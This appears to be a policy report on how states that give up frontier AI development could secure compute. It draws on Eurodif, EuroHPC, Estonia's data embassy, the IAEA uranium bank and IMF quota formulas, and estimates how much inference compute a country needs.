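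The terms of Iran's participation appear in *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a judgment by France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation. In February 1975, Iran agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Another agreement gave Iran's atomic energy organization control of 10 percent of Eurodif's capital and a right to the same share of the plant's enriched uranium. Iran held the stake indirectly, through its 40 percent share of Sofidif, a joint company with France that owned 25 percent of Eurodif. Iran also had to pay for its uranium. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that it paid a further $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

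The plant started up in 1979, the year of the Islamic Revolution. Iran's new government stopped placing orders and paying its bills, and in June it announced that it was abandoning the nuclear program and would buy no more enriched uranium. Eurodif never delivered any fuel to Iran, at first because Iran did not want it.

Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration to recover their losses and asked a Paris court to freeze the money that France owed Iran on the loan, provisionally put at nine billion francs. Iran argued that a foreign state's assets were immune and that French courts should not intervene while arbitration was under way. An appeal court lifted the freeze in 1982, but the Court of Cassation overturned that decision in 1984 and rejected Iran's final appeals in 1989. It reasoned that Iran had committed the money to a commercial project and could not claim immunity when its partners in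 that project sought compensation.

By 1991, Iran wanted uranium again, and in July the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt* relayed French press reports that a last-minute Iranian request had stopped the signing of a settlement. The two governments settled at the end of the year, and Iran received $1.6 billion for the loan and interest and remained an indirect shareholder. According to Arms Control Today, France refused to deliver uranium because, in its view, the supply contract had expired in 1990. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that the 1991 agreements gave Iran neither access to the technology nor any right to take enriched uranium. Iran was still entitled to dividends, but France blocked them in 2007 under a UN Security Council resolution that froze the Iranian agency's funds.

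Iran cites the episode as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. But Iran defaulted first, and France eventually repaid the loan with interest. The history supports a narrower complaint, that Iran kept its 10 percent of the shares but lost its claim to 10 percent of the uranium. A state that leaves a program and later returns may find that it still owns part of the plant but can no longer use it. A state with a share of a data center would be more exposed in one respect, because it couldn't stockpile chip-hours against a cutoff as it could reactor fuel.

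### Running the site and settling disputes

Eurodif's foreign partners took no part in operating the plant. This kept the technology from them, but Arms Control Today notes that it also made it hard for them to judge decisions such as investments in new equipment. French law alone governed the venture. Urenco, a rival enrichment company, avoids that inequality between host and partners by operating under a treaty between Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

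Under EuroHPC, the host operates the machine but must have a certified procedure for auditing its costs and the hours each user receives, and must send the governing board a report every January. The Court of Justice of the European Union, rather than the host country's courts, has the final say in disputes over the hosting agreement. Rival states have no such common court, so their agreement would have to name arbitrators. In light of the Eurodif dispute, it would also have to settle whether the host's courts may freeze a member's assets or machine time while a case is pending.

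Suspending one user is much less disruptive than suspending a whole country. If a university appears to be running a forbidden training job, the operator may need to stop it within minutes. The operator could do this on listed grounds, subject to a quick review, while the rest of the country's share keeps running. Cutting off an entire state would shut down its hospitals' AI services along with the suspect job, so the joint governing body, not the host alone, should probably make that decision. Neither rule would physically prevent a host that controls the building and its power supply from cutting off a member. The members could agree on compensation for a wrongful cutoff, or divide each state's share between sites in two countries. A reserve that one state owns abroad would also be exposed to a cutoff by its host.

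Emergencies are another reason for interruption. LUMI keeps a "director's share" for urgent work, such as simulations during a pandemic or for national security. Members of a quota agreement would want to fix the size of such a reserve in advance. Otherwise, a host could declare an emergency whenever it wanted other members' computing time.

### Unused time, trade and replacement

Shared machines are too expensive to leave idle, so operators take back time that goes unused. Under NAISS's *LUMI Sweden Fall 2025 call*, a project that has used no more than 40 percent of its hours after six months loses 40 percent of its original allocation. CSC keeps a waiting list of projects that can use hours freed up later. These rules are sensible for researchers, but applied to countries, they would penalize a state whose hospitals were slow to adopt AI, and could leave it without capacity just as demand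 grew. It would be fairer to lend the state's idle chips to others for short periods and return them on notice, perhaps with a payment to the state.

Letting states save their hours is riskier. If the state with a tenth of the 100,000-chip site saved half of its annual hours and spent them all in December, it would need nearly 59,000 chips that month on top of its usual share, and other members would have to give them up. If the chips were H100-equivalents running at 40 percent utilization, the saved hours would also be enough for a training run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Limiting how many hours a state may carry forward, or how many chips it may use at once, would address both problems.

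The gigafactory amendment lets states transfer access time only by giving it to EuroHPC, which uses it mainly for start-ups and small companies. The gift does not count toward the state's financial contribution. A right to sell would be worth more to a poor country that could not yet use its whole quota. But a buyer could combine the shares of ten states with 10,000 chips each, and 100,000 chips are enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The governing body would therefore have to approve sales and count the purchased time against the buyer's ceiling. Pooling shares for a common purpose, such as a medical service for several neighboring countries, would need similar checks because it combines the same number of chips.

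All of these rights lose value as the hardware ages. When EuroHPC upgrades a machine, the EU keeps its share of the original and gains extra time only in proportion to what it pays for the upgrade. Under the same rule, a state with 10 percent of a site would fall to 5 percent if the site's capacity doubled and the state paid nothing toward the upgrade. After five years, EuroHPC may sell or decommission its largest machines, or transfer them to the host, which must pay their residual value. The 2025 gigafactory draft would instead convert the residual value into further access time for the EU, which would suit a state that wants compute more than cash.

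Countries must contribute again to get a share of a successor machine. LUMI-AI, which will stand at the same data center in Kajaani from 2027, should have ten times the AI capacity of LUMI. LUMI has eleven partner countries, while EuroHPC JU lists six for LUMI-AI, and Sweden is not one of them. Sweden will keep its 3.5 percent of LUMI, but that will amount to only about 0.3 percent of the two machines' combined AI capacity. Norway did join LUMI-AI, and is paying €20.4 million toward a program of more than €612 million for just over 3 percent of the machine, according to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026).

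A state that forgoes frontier development would have to get the supplier to commit to these renewals at the outset, while the state can still offer its restraint in return. By the Council's estimate, a tenth of a gigafactory costs €300 million to €500 million. If the chips last five years, someone will have to pay for most of the equipment again in the early 2030s.

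## What would a national compute reserve hosted abroad guarantee?

A state with a share of a joint data center has to agree with the other members on queues, upgrades and emergencies. A hosted reserve would serve that state alone, so it could avoid much of this negotiation. The host would provide the building, electricity and guards, and the state would depend on one government instead of several partners.

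### Why put the machines abroad?

Speed is the best economic reason to host a reserve abroad. In the financial model that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy built with Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, a one-year delay costs an American data center more than a doubling of electricity prices would. Losing the usual state tax incentives costs about 60 percent as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers cost about a third as much. The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) lead the model's country rankings largely because major projects move fastest there. Germany, which has the longest timelines, comes last. A government facing a wait as long as Germany's for a grid connection could have compute years earlier by placing it in a faster country.

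These rankings can change quickly. With a one-year delay, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A war that slowed Emirati projects by a year and a half would push the UAE down to fourth. The model measures returns to investors, so it cannot show how a year without AI services would affect a country's hospitals.

Cheap electricity is a weaker reason to go abroad. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in compute among 85 countries. Hardware accounts for roughly 90 percent of the cost of a unit of compute and sells at similar prices everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries. If a reserve costs $100 million a year, moving it to the cheapest location might save $20 million at most. Borrowing costs can matter as much. Lokshin calculates that if a local operator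 in a developing country pays ten percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company, its costs rise by about $0.29 per GPU-hour. For 10,000 GPUs running all year, that is about $25 million.

Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer in Lokshin's model but has only 5 megawatts of data center capacity and almost no foreign investment in the industry. If each H100-equivalent draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a reserve of 10,000 of them would need 14 megawatts. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract far more investment, although they rank in the middle on cost.

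Lokshin concludes that low-cost countries mainly lack institutional credibility, which includes stable regulation, enforceable rules on data, reliable power contracts and good political relations with buyers. Lokshin's model adds a premium to the price to represent distrust between two countries, and developing countries then lose nearly all their potential sales to rich ones. The size of this effect depends on the premium Lokshin assigned. But the reasoning applies more strongly to a hosted reserve than to ordinary cloud services, because a company can move its work to another provider within weeks, while a state may have no other host ready.

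A state may also want machines abroad because its own territory is unsafe. This was Estonia's reason for creating what Euronews (2019) called probably the world's first "data embassy".

### What Luxembourg promised Estonia

In 2007, a wave of cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites. Estonia later decided to keep copies of critical government data in Luxembourg, so that public services could continue if a disaster, power failure or attack disabled its data centers at home. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation calls this aim "digital continuity".

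The two prime ministers signed the agreement on June 20, 2017. Its text appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), Luxembourg's bill to approve the agreement. In the accompanying commentary, the government explained that the site is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. The negotiators therefore had to write out each protection, and they borrowed many from that convention.

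Luxembourg leases Estonia a dedicated space "in full working condition", and Estonia owns the equipment inside. Article 3 makes the space inviolable, so no Luxembourg official, including police and soldiers, may enter without the approval of Estonia's representative, although the agreement presumes approval in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg must also give the space the same protection against intrusion and damage as its own facilities. According to the commentary, this means meeting NATO's standards for physical security.

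Under Article 5, Estonia's equipment and software licenses are immune from every form of legal process. A similar clause for a compute reserve would stop a creditor from having the host's courts seize a foreign state's chips. Such a clause would have mattered in the Eurodif dispute, in which French courts froze money that France owed Iran.

Article 6 treats the stored data as Estonian state archives, which Luxembourg may not search or requisition. It also lets Estonia use any encryption for its communications, bars Luxembourg from censoring or restricting them, and gives the site the same priority as diplomatic missions if an event beyond the parties' control interrupts them. A compute reserve would need this article at least as much as a data embassy does, because the reserve's owner could use the chips only over a network.

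If the two governments cannot settle a dispute, three arbitrators decide it. Each side names one, and those two choose a third who is a citizen of neither country. If a government fails to appoint its arbitrator within three months, the other can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment, so a host could not block a case by refusing to take part.

Either Estonia or Luxembourg can end their agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg must then hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If nobody can identify that person, as might happen after an invasion, Luxembourg must guard everything as it guards its own archives until a legal representative appears. For compute, the notice period may be more valuable than these custody rules. If chips last five years, a host that gave notice at the end of the third year would have to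 keep housing them until they were due for replacement.

The agreement has no article on electricity, cooling or new hardware, though a separate lease sets out other obligations and may cover some of these. The agreement also sets no compensation for interruptions. These omissions matter less for a site that stores backup copies than they would for one that provides a country's daily AI services.

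Article 7 forbids Estonia to use the site for anything incompatible with the agreement's purpose, but Luxembourg's officials cannot go in to check. If a state that had agreed to forgo frontier AI development had the same immunity, it could run a forbidden training job without being inspected. Its hosting agreement would have to give named inspectors standing permission to enter, while still excluding the host's police.

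### Digital embassies for AI

In January 2026, G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, announced a "Digital Embassies" framework that would extend the embassy idea from storing data to running AI systems. Governments would first sign agreements on whose laws apply to the data and systems at a site. G42's subsidiary Core42 would then apply those rules through a system of controls called Greenshield, which governs who can log in, how data moves, and what records auditors can see. Microsoft's cloud services would support some of this.

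G42 compares sovereignty to a flag that travels with a workload. A ministry could run a model in Abu Dhabi under its own country's law, then move it to a site in Europe under the same law. The company is developing a 5-gigawatt AI campus in the UAE, from which it expects to reach about half the world's population with a network delay below 60 milliseconds. That is fast enough for most inference, so distance alone would not prevent a foreign hospital from using the campus.

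The offer is partly commercial. According to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026), G42 presents its sites as a hedge against natural disasters and cybercrime, and as a cheaper choice for countries where energy and land are expensive. If Lokshin's estimates are right, the energy savings would be modest. A government that would otherwise wait years for its own data center has more to gain.

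G42 described talks with partner countries in January but named no government that had signed. In February, it agreed with a Vietnamese consortium to develop cloud infrastructure across Vietnam, backed by a $1 billion commitment (PR Newswire, 2026). In October, it signed initial agreements to explore AI infrastructure in Greece (Nagraj, 2026). Both deals concern infrastructure in the partner's own country, not hosting a foreign state's machines in Abu Dhabi.

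Other governments have moved slowly too. Monaco followed Estonia in setting up a data embassy in Luxembourg in 2021. Bahrain passed a law to attract data embassies in 2018, and Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 with several models, from full autonomy for the guest state to a hybrid in which Saudi courts would assist foreign courts. Semafor reported in January 2026 that the Saudi draft was not yet law and that few countries had adopted data embassies. *Data embassies* (Nighat, 2026) reports that India was still exploring an arrangement with the UAE in August.

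G42's announcement also promises no amount of compute, no schedule for replacing chips and no period of notice.

### Who can switch the machines off?

Nighat, a researcher at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, argues that data embassies risk being "all form, no substance". The guest state keeps legal authority, but others run the equipment. Microsoft helped make Estonia's project technically viable, and Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia supported its cloud infrastructure. Saudi Arabia's plans rely on agreements with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. Nighat borrows the phrase "sovereignty-as-a-service" from Grohmann and Costa Barbosa, who use it to describe technology companies selling digital independence as a product that runs on the companies' own infrastructure.

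A foreign company that sells a state a server outright may have no way to turn it off. The state depends more on a supplier that provides ongoing services, such as renewing software licenses, repairing machines or managing user accounts. A state negotiating for a hosted reserve could reduce this dependence by owning the hardware, running software that works without the supplier's servers, and employing its own administrators.

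A national compute reserve hosted abroad would still depend on the host for electricity. The analogy with stored data is misleading here because Estonia has its original data at home and would lose only a backup if Luxembourg cut the power. A state whose chips are all abroad has no second set at home. Encryption can keep a host from reading data on disks it has seized, but it cannot keep chips running without power.

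A host could cut off the reserve's computing without breaking the clauses on entry and seizure. During a power shortage, its grid operator might disconnect all large users, including the reserve, to keep homes heated. Unless the hosting agreement specified where the reserve stood in the order of disconnection, the guest state would have little ground to complain.

Legal immunity does not protect a reserve from attack by someone other than the host. In March 2026, drones struck Amazon Web Services data centers in West Asia. Airports stopped operating and the stock market closed, according to Nighat. A state that had moved its compute to the Gulf because building there is quick would have exposed it to that war. Dividing the reserve equally between two distant hosts would limit the loss from one attack or one hostile government to half.

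Nighat also points out that no standard legal framework exists for data embassies, so each pair of states must negotiate its own treaty and trust one another to keep it. EU law backed the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, which already had good relations. A state that forgoes frontier AI development might have neither advantage with a distant supplier.

Access to a reserve can also depend on a third government. American technology in the UAE is subject to a series of commitments to Washington, and the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents these commitments as a reason for American confidence. A country with a reserve in Abu Dhabi would therefore need the continued goodwill of both the United States and the UAE.

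### When a supplier government changes its mind

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly it can withdraw AI services from foreign users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on June 12 to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

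As Anthropic understood it, officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse. The company replied that the method had revealed minor weaknesses, which other public models could also find. Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. Both models were available to their usual customers again by July 1, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic said it would give federal authorities early access to future frontier models for testing.

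The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. S&P Global (2026) reported that the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

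In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. But the June letter treated remote access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the department lacked that power. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

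A forgoing state would have reason to worry that a decision in Washington could cut off service abroad with so little to prevent or delay it. Luxembourg would have to give Estonia 24 months' notice, whereas Anthropic's customers got none. The order made no exception for allies or harmless uses, so even a hospital in a friendly country would have lost access to the models. When the government began to relax the restriction, it started with American organizations. Even a generous contract with a company could not have prevented any of this, because the company had to obey its own government.

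But the order covered only two of Anthropic's models. The others kept running, and the order did not affect anyone's hardware. A foreign government with its own chips and a downloaded copy of an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters) could have carried on as before. The United States also had no treaty with the affected users, so the episode is poor evidence of how it would treat a formal promise. The interruption lasted 19 days, and the stated reason for it was unrelated to pressuring a foreign state.

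The consequences for a hosted reserve depend on its location. If the chips were in the United States, officials could extend the June reasoning from remote use of a model to remote use of a chip, and order the operator to cut off the foreign owner that same evening. The department's November rule on remote access makes such an order more plausible. A treaty could prevent it only if American law gave the treaty priority over export controls.

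If the chips were in a third country and needed no American software to run, the US government could still block replacements and spare parts by letter, but the reserve would lose capacity gradually. If 5 percent of the working chips failed each year, a reserve of 10,000 would still have about 8,100 after four years, although by then they would be far behind the newest hardware. The state would therefore have time to negotiate or find another supplier.

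The June order also exposed a risk that more chips would not remove. A state that has promised not to develop frontier models must get its best models from someone else. If its ministries use those models through an American company's service, they could lose access and be left with a working national reserve but no suitable model to run on it. The agreement could require the supplier to place a copy of an approved model inside the reserve. The copy would gradually fall behind newer versions, but nobody could withdraw it just by sending a letter.

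### A reserve owned by a neutral body

States that buy nuclear fuel have long worried that suppliers might cut them off for political reasons, and the IAEA now keeps a reserve for these states. It holds low-enriched uranium (LEU), the material used to make fuel for most power reactors. The IAEA's Board of Governors approved the reserve in 2010, and it began operating in December 2019 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA owns the uranium, Kazakhstan hosts it and the plant looks after it.

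The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational* says this is typically enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or for three partial reloads. An IAEA overview says it could power a large city for three years. With about 440 power reactors in the world in 2021, the bank could supply one customer but not an entire region.

Donors including the European Union, the United States, the UAE, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036. The IAEA had to negotiate transit agreements with Russia and China because Kazakhstan is landlocked. The first delivery, from France, took more than four weeks by truck, ship and train.

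A state must meet five conditions to draw on the reserve, as the IAEA explains:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of LEU to one of its power plants.
- It cannot get LEU on the market, from another state or by any other means.
- The IAEA's latest safeguards report found no diversion of its declared nuclear material.
- The Board of Governors is not considering any issue about its safeguards.
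- It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that covers the uranium it will receive.

The agency's Director General judges whether a request meets these criteria, which the board approved in advance. That should make it harder for a government to block a delivery for political reasons, although a rival with influence on the board could try to keep a safeguards issue open. The recipient pays the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and needs the IAEA's agreement to enrich the uranium further or pass it on.

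According to the plant's operator, cited in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, nobody had requested any of the uranium at the time. This may be because the commercial market has worked well enough, or because the bank discourages cutoffs, since a supplier gains less by withholding fuel that its customer can get elsewhere. The lack of requests doesn't show which explanation is right, and no state has tested whether the IAEA would release the uranium promptly during a serious dispute.

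### Why compute is harder to bank

An international agency could adopt similar rules for compute. A state that had given up frontier AI development and kept its promises could use machines under neutral control if its supplier cut it off, without having to prove its case to the supplier. The conditions for release would be fairly easy to adapt, but the stock itself would be harder to replicate.

Uranium keeps for years with little attention beyond guards, accounting and regular recertification of its 60 cylinders. Stored chips lose value as faster ones appear, and unused computing time can't be saved for later. An agency that left 10,000 H100-equivalents idle for a year would lose 87.6 million chip-hours. At the $31,000 per chip implied by Scher and colleagues' figures, the chips alone would cost $310 million, twice what donors pledged for the uranium bank. The agency would have to spend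 a similar amount after about five years to keep the reserve useful.

Neither the IAEA nor Kazakhstan can withhold uranium once a state has received it, but the neutral host of a compute reserve could cut off a state's access at any time, because the state would be using chips that stay in the host country. The agency could instead ship the chips to the state, but the state would need a building with power ready for them, and other governments would worry about what it might train.

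The agency could avoid leaving its chips idle by renting them to companies and universities on the condition that they give them up within hours if a state needs emergency compute. Rents would cover part of the cost, and regular use would keep the machines in working order. Tenants would want a discount for the risk of losing access. The agency would also need to rehearse moving a country's models and data onto the machines, because a hospital could not wait weeks for the transfer the way a power plant can wait for fuel to arrive by train.

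The size of a neutral reserve would still be a problem because many states could lose their compute at once. A reactor operator may lose its fuel supplier while hundreds of others keep theirs, but the June order reached every foreign country on the same evening. If ten states with quotas of 10,000 H100-equivalents each lost their compute together, a reserve of 10,000 could give each of them only 1,000. That might keep the most urgent medical and emergency services running while governments negotiated, if each state had already decided which services those were.

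## How large should a country's quota be?

A scheme that serves several states needs a rule for how much compute each one gets. Governments have come closest to setting national amounts by limiting exports rather than guaranteeing supply. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion capped compute exports to most countries, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security. Each of those countries had the same limit of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, which its government could double by aligning its technology-security rules with those of the United States.

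The Trump administration rescinded the framework within months. It then announced a deal that, according to CNAS, would let the United Arab Emirates, a country of about 11 million people, import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. That is thirty times the annual rate under the old ceiling. The increase seems to reflect diplomacy more than a need for computing power.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, is the closest thing to a published target for a region's share. In the scenario's optimistic ending, Europe raises its share of world compute from 5 percent to 15 percent by 2031, on the way to a share near its roughly 25 percent of world GDP. This is a goal for construction in Europe, and no one would be obliged to supply the chips. It still uses economic output as the measure of a fair share, which is one of several that negotiators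 could choose.

### What could a share be based on?

Equal shares would give every state the same amount of computing power, just as every state has one vote in the UN General Assembly. Small countries would gain the most per person. The five Nordic countries would receive five shares and India one, although India has about fifty times as many people. Because equal shares reward signing regardless of a country's size, they could suit a supplier that wants as many signatories as possible.

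Dividing the compute by population treats people, rather than states, equally, and favors large, poor countries. It also tracks the cost of inference, which rises with the number of users. A supplier might object that people without electricity or internet access cannot use their share yet, leaving much of the compute idle at first.

Quotas based on economic output would favor rich countries. These countries would receive roughly the computing power they might have bought anyway, so this basis would disturb the market least, but it would also provide the least help to countries that struggle to get computing power on the market.

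A quota could instead be based on a forecast of how much computing a country's people and institutions will use. This would favor countries that already use AI widely and encourage governments to exaggerate their needs. If the forecast relied on past use, a ministry would have a reason to run pointless computing jobs before each review.

EuroHPC divides machine time mostly according to how much each participant paid. This rewards investors and keeps a project solvent, but it is a poor way to set quotas for states that promise to forgo frontier AI development, because their main contribution is that promise.

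Basing quotas on the program each country gives up is the only approach that rewards restraint directly. China would gain the most, followed by the few other countries with programs to stop. Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the UAE as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities in January 2025. A country with no program would get nothing, even though it had given up the option of ever starting one. Governments might also announce programs to be compensated for canceling them. Negotiators could discourage this by counting only the chips and staff that a program had on a date before the talks began.

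How large a quota should be depends on its purpose. Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for sharing AI's benefits into economic development, technological self-determination and geopolitical interests. A quota meant for development would be based on population, perhaps with extra weight for poor countries, while one meant for self-determination would give every state a minimum. A supplier that mainly wants to stop dangerous projects would do little more than compensate states for giving them up. It would then have nothing to offer the many states that have no such projects but whose cooperation it needs for inspections and export controls.

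### Dividing one million H100-equivalents

Suppose suppliers set aside one million H100-equivalents for Indonesia, Kenya and Norway. The example is illustrative and uses rounded 2024 figures for population and GDP at market exchange rates.

| Country | Population | GDP | Equal shares | By population | By output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 283 million | $1.40 trillion | 333,000 | 821,000 | 700,000 |
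| Kenya | 56 million | $0.12 trillion | 333,000 | 163,000 | 60,000 |
| Norway | 5.6 million | $0.48 trillion | 333,000 | 16,000 | 240,000 |

If every country received the same quota, Norway would have about 60 H100-equivalents per thousand people, Kenya 6 and Indonesia just over 1. Dividing the total by population would give all three countries 2.9 per thousand, which for Norway is a twentieth of its equal share. Dividing it by economic output would give Norway 43 per thousand and Kenya 1.

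Kenya and Norway both do best with equal shares, so they could outvote Indonesia if the three held a vote. In a larger group, the many small states would also favor equal shares, while the suppliers would probably care most about the few large states.

A country's share also depends on how output is measured. Using GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, would cut Norway's share from 24 percent to roughly 10 percent. Chips sell at similar prices everywhere, so GDP at market exchange rates better reflects how many each country could have bought. Purchasing power parity is a better guide to how much economic activity could use AI.

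A pool of one million H100-equivalents is large for three countries but modest for the industry. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's custom chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the pool would equal about half of what one supplier delivered in that quarter.

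Those chips would still have to come from someone. CNAS (2026) describes chip production as a binding constraint on how fast companies can add compute. Europe 2031 assumes that a larger European share would come mostly out of the American share, because factories are already running near capacity. However, Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A supplier state could therefore fill a quota with chips from other uses, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see on social media, without taking any from its frontier companies.

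### How the IMF combines several bases

States have argued over a similar formula for decades at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that run short of foreign currency. A member's IMF quota determines how much it pays in, most of its votes and how much it can normally borrow. The IMF calculates quota shares from GDP, openness, variability and international reserves. Under the formula that members agreed in 2008, the calculation is:

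calculated share = (0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the country's share of the world total, and the IMF rescales the results so that they add up to 100 percent. GDP is a blend, 60 percent at market exchange rates and 40 percent at purchasing power parity. Openness measures trade and other payments across borders. Variability measures how much a country's foreign receipts and capital flows fluctuate, which indicates how likely it is to need a loan. Reserves indicate how much it could contribute. The formula does not include population.

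The exponent of 0.95 slightly narrows the differences between countries. A country with 200 times another's weighted share gets 153 times its quota. The IMF's 2015 paper *Quota Formula* also simulated an exponent of 0.925, which would reduce the ratio to about 134.

IMF members still dispute the variables in the quota formula. The IMF's *Quota Formula Review* compared the indicators of openness and variability with countries' actual need for the Fund's resources. The same check would be useful for any stand-in for need in a compute agreement, such as the number of internet users. A 2016 Brookings essay proposed an illustrative formula that adds each country's share of world population and gives more weight to GDP and less to cross-border transactions and reserves.

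The formula guides negotiations but doesn't decide their outcome. Members' actual quotas differ from their calculated ones, and any change needs 85 percent of the votes, which gives the United States a veto. The Brookings essay considers dropping formulas and letting the most influential members bargain, but warns that this would weaken the idea that countries' relative standing should be measured objectively. An objective measure is the main attraction of a formula for a small state that forgoes frontier AI development, because such a state would have little power in open bargaining with a supplier.

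In a hypothetical example, a compute formula could give 50 percent of the weight to population, 30 percent to output and 20 percent to equal shares. Indonesia would receive 687,000 of the million H100-equivalents, Kenya 166,000 and Norway 147,000. Moving ten percentage points of weight from population to output would take 12,000 from Indonesia and 10,000 from Kenya and increase Norway's share by 22,000, or 15 percent. Governments would presumably calculate these effects before the talks and argue for the weights that favored them.

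An IMF member with a larger quota must also pay in more, which gives it some reason not to ask for too much. The IMF comparison is therefore limited, because a forgoing state that pays nothing for its compute lacks that reason.

### How much compute does a country need?

Formulas divide a pool but do not show whether anyone's share is enough. For that, negotiators would need to estimate use. As an illustration, take a country of 50 million people who each use 20,000 tokens a day. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the total includes both the text that people send to a model and the text it produces. If the model needs 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token and the chips run at 20 percent utilization, then:

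- The country uses 10^12 tokens a day, which takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Spread over 86,400 seconds, that is 2.3 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
- One H100-equivalent delivers 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 20 percent utilization, so the country needs about 12,000 of them.

If demand at the busiest hour is 50 percent above this daily average, the country needs more than 17,000 to avoid delays.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that an average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, has around 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output. The example's 20,000 tokens are therefore about three requests per person per day. A model performs about two operations for each parameter it uses to process a token, so the example assumes about 100 billion of these "active" parameters. Attention, which relates each token to the earlier text, requires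 additional operations, especially when the text is long.

Using a different AI model could change the answer by more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can produce 400,000 output tokens per second from Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, when each request has eight times as much input as output. At that rate, four racks would handle the country's 10^12 tokens a day. Their 288 chips amount to roughly 700 H100-equivalents, one-sixteenth of the first estimate. The figure is low partly because Kimi K2.6 has only 32 billion active parameters, the racks do much of their arithmetic at 4-bit precision, and the estimate assumes they are always busy.

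A need-based quota therefore depends on which model people are entitled to use. A supplier could base its offer on a small, efficient model that is adequate for today's work. The state giving up frontier development would want enough computing power to run larger models, particularly if it expected other countries' hospitals and companies to use them.

AI agents raise the estimate again. An agent carries out a long task by calling a model many times, rereading much of the same material each time. Epoch AI reports that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million tokens per person per day. If 1 percent of the 50 million people used tokens at that rate, they would use nearly twelve times as many as the whole population uses for ordinary requests.

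The extra compute depends on how much earlier work the system can reuse. Chips can store the results of processing a text in a memory cache so that the model does not have to process it again. The table adds heavy agent users to the basic estimate of 12,000. It assumes 25 input tokens for every output token, the ratio Epoch AI uses for typical coding agents.

| Share of people who use agents at Meta's rate | H100-equivalents if 80 percent of agents' input comes from a cache | H100-equivalents with no cache |
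|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 percent | 43,000 | 148,000 |
| 5 percent | 169,000 | 692,000 |

Heavy use by even 1 percent of the population would mean that it had spread well beyond programming. Epoch AI estimates that there are about 30 million software engineers, less than 0.4 percent of the world's population, and a 2025 survey found that only 47 percent of developers used AI daily. But some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At one leading model's prices, that buys about five times the output that Epoch AI infers for Meta's employees.

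FLOP also become a poorer guide to need as agents handle longer texts. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000. The drop comes partly from the extra input and partly from the time chips spend moving stored text in and out of memory. A state could therefore receive all the H100-equivalents it had negotiated and still find that its agents run slowly on long texts.

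### Which unit should the promise use?

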